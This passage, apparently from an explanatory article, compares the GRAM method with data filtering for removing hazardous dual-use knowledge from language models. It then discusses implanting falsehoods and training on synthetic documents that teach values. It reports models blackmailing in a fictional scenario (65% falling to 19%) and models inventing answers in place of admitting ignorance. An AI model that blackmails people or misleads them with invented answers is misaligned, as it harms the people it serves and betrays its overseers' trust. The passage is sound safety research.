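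In a small test with children's stories, GRAM averaged 0.95 on the topics it was meant to keep, compared with 0.96 for models trained separately on filtered data. On stories about deadlines, one of the removed topics, GRAM scored 0.61 and filtering scored 0.65. Scores on a removed topic can stay this high because much of the skill of predicting a story is general language skill, which the model learns from other topics. With realistic data on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language, a GRAM model with 800 million weights again roughly matched filtering, using about a fifth of the training compute.

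GRAM did better than filtering when half of the training data had no labels. It scored 0.60 on the removed subjects, compared with 0.85 for filtering, which had to treat the unlabelled documents as harmless. Roland and colleagues suggest that once a module specialises in virology, what the model learns from unlabelled virology papers tends to be stored in that module too. This is a practical advantage because no company can label its pretraining data perfectly.

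The removed knowledge became harder to restore as the models grew from 50 million to 5 billion weights, though the largest sizes had only one training run each. The restoration test was also mild, with about half a million tokens of further training, compared with the 300 million that O'Brien and colleagues used. All the scores measure how well a model predicts text, so they don't show whether it could help someone with a dangerous task.

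Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says that no Claude model uses GRAM and that the company isn't sure any ever will. Some dual-use abilities may be too closely tied to general knowledge for any method to separate them. A model would also retain the supporting knowledge that lets it work out a hazardous fact again.

An ignorant model could also mislead the doctor, because it might invent an answer instead of admitting that it doesn't know. None of these experiments tested which it would do. Developers can train an ignorant model to admit its ignorance without weakening their safeguard, but training an overwritten model to recognise which of its answers are unreliable would undo the overwriting.

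Filtering and GRAM both have to start in pretraining, so neither helps with a model that already exists. The argument for training in falsehoods is strongest for such a model, because the developer's only other options are refusals and ordinary unlearning.

### Synthetic documents that teach values

Since the debate between Kulveit and Marks, developers have begun to use synthetic documents for a different purpose, which is to improve how models behave. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic researchers, including Marks, trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave well. In one experiment, this training reduced a model's rate of blackmail in a fictional scenario from 65% to 19%. Anthropic has applied the paper's techniques to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5.

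These documents aren't false the way a recipe that says to bake a cake at 450°F is. The stories are clearly fictional, and some of the documents describe what Anthropic wants Claude to be like. Others describe how Claude tends to behave. Those descriptions might be inaccurate when written, but the training is meant to make them true.

Even so, Kulveit's objection matters more now that developers use training documents to teach a model what it is and what it should value. Kutasov and colleagues think documents teach this better than conversations do because models normally acquire knowledge from such text. If a company also used such documents to implant falsehoods about toxins, a model that knew about it would have some reason to doubt the documents about its values too.

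So far there is little sign that models reason this way. When Slocum and colleagues taught a model about SDF before implanting falsehoods, it believed them just as strongly as it did without that teaching. This is reassuring for developers worried about the channel, but it also suggests that the model had no defence against being misled. The experiment measured only belief in the falsehoods, not trust in other things its developers might tell it.

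Researchers could test Kulveit's prediction by training falsehoods over the hazardous knowledge in one copy of a model, telling that copy they had done so, and training another copy on the same number of true documents. They would then give both copies the same documents about values and the same sincere offer of a deal. If the first copy learned the values less well or trusted the offer less, developers would have a strong practical reason to keep falsehoods out of deployed models. If the copies behaved alike, that would answer the practical objection, but not Kulveit's view that developers shouldn't lie to models.
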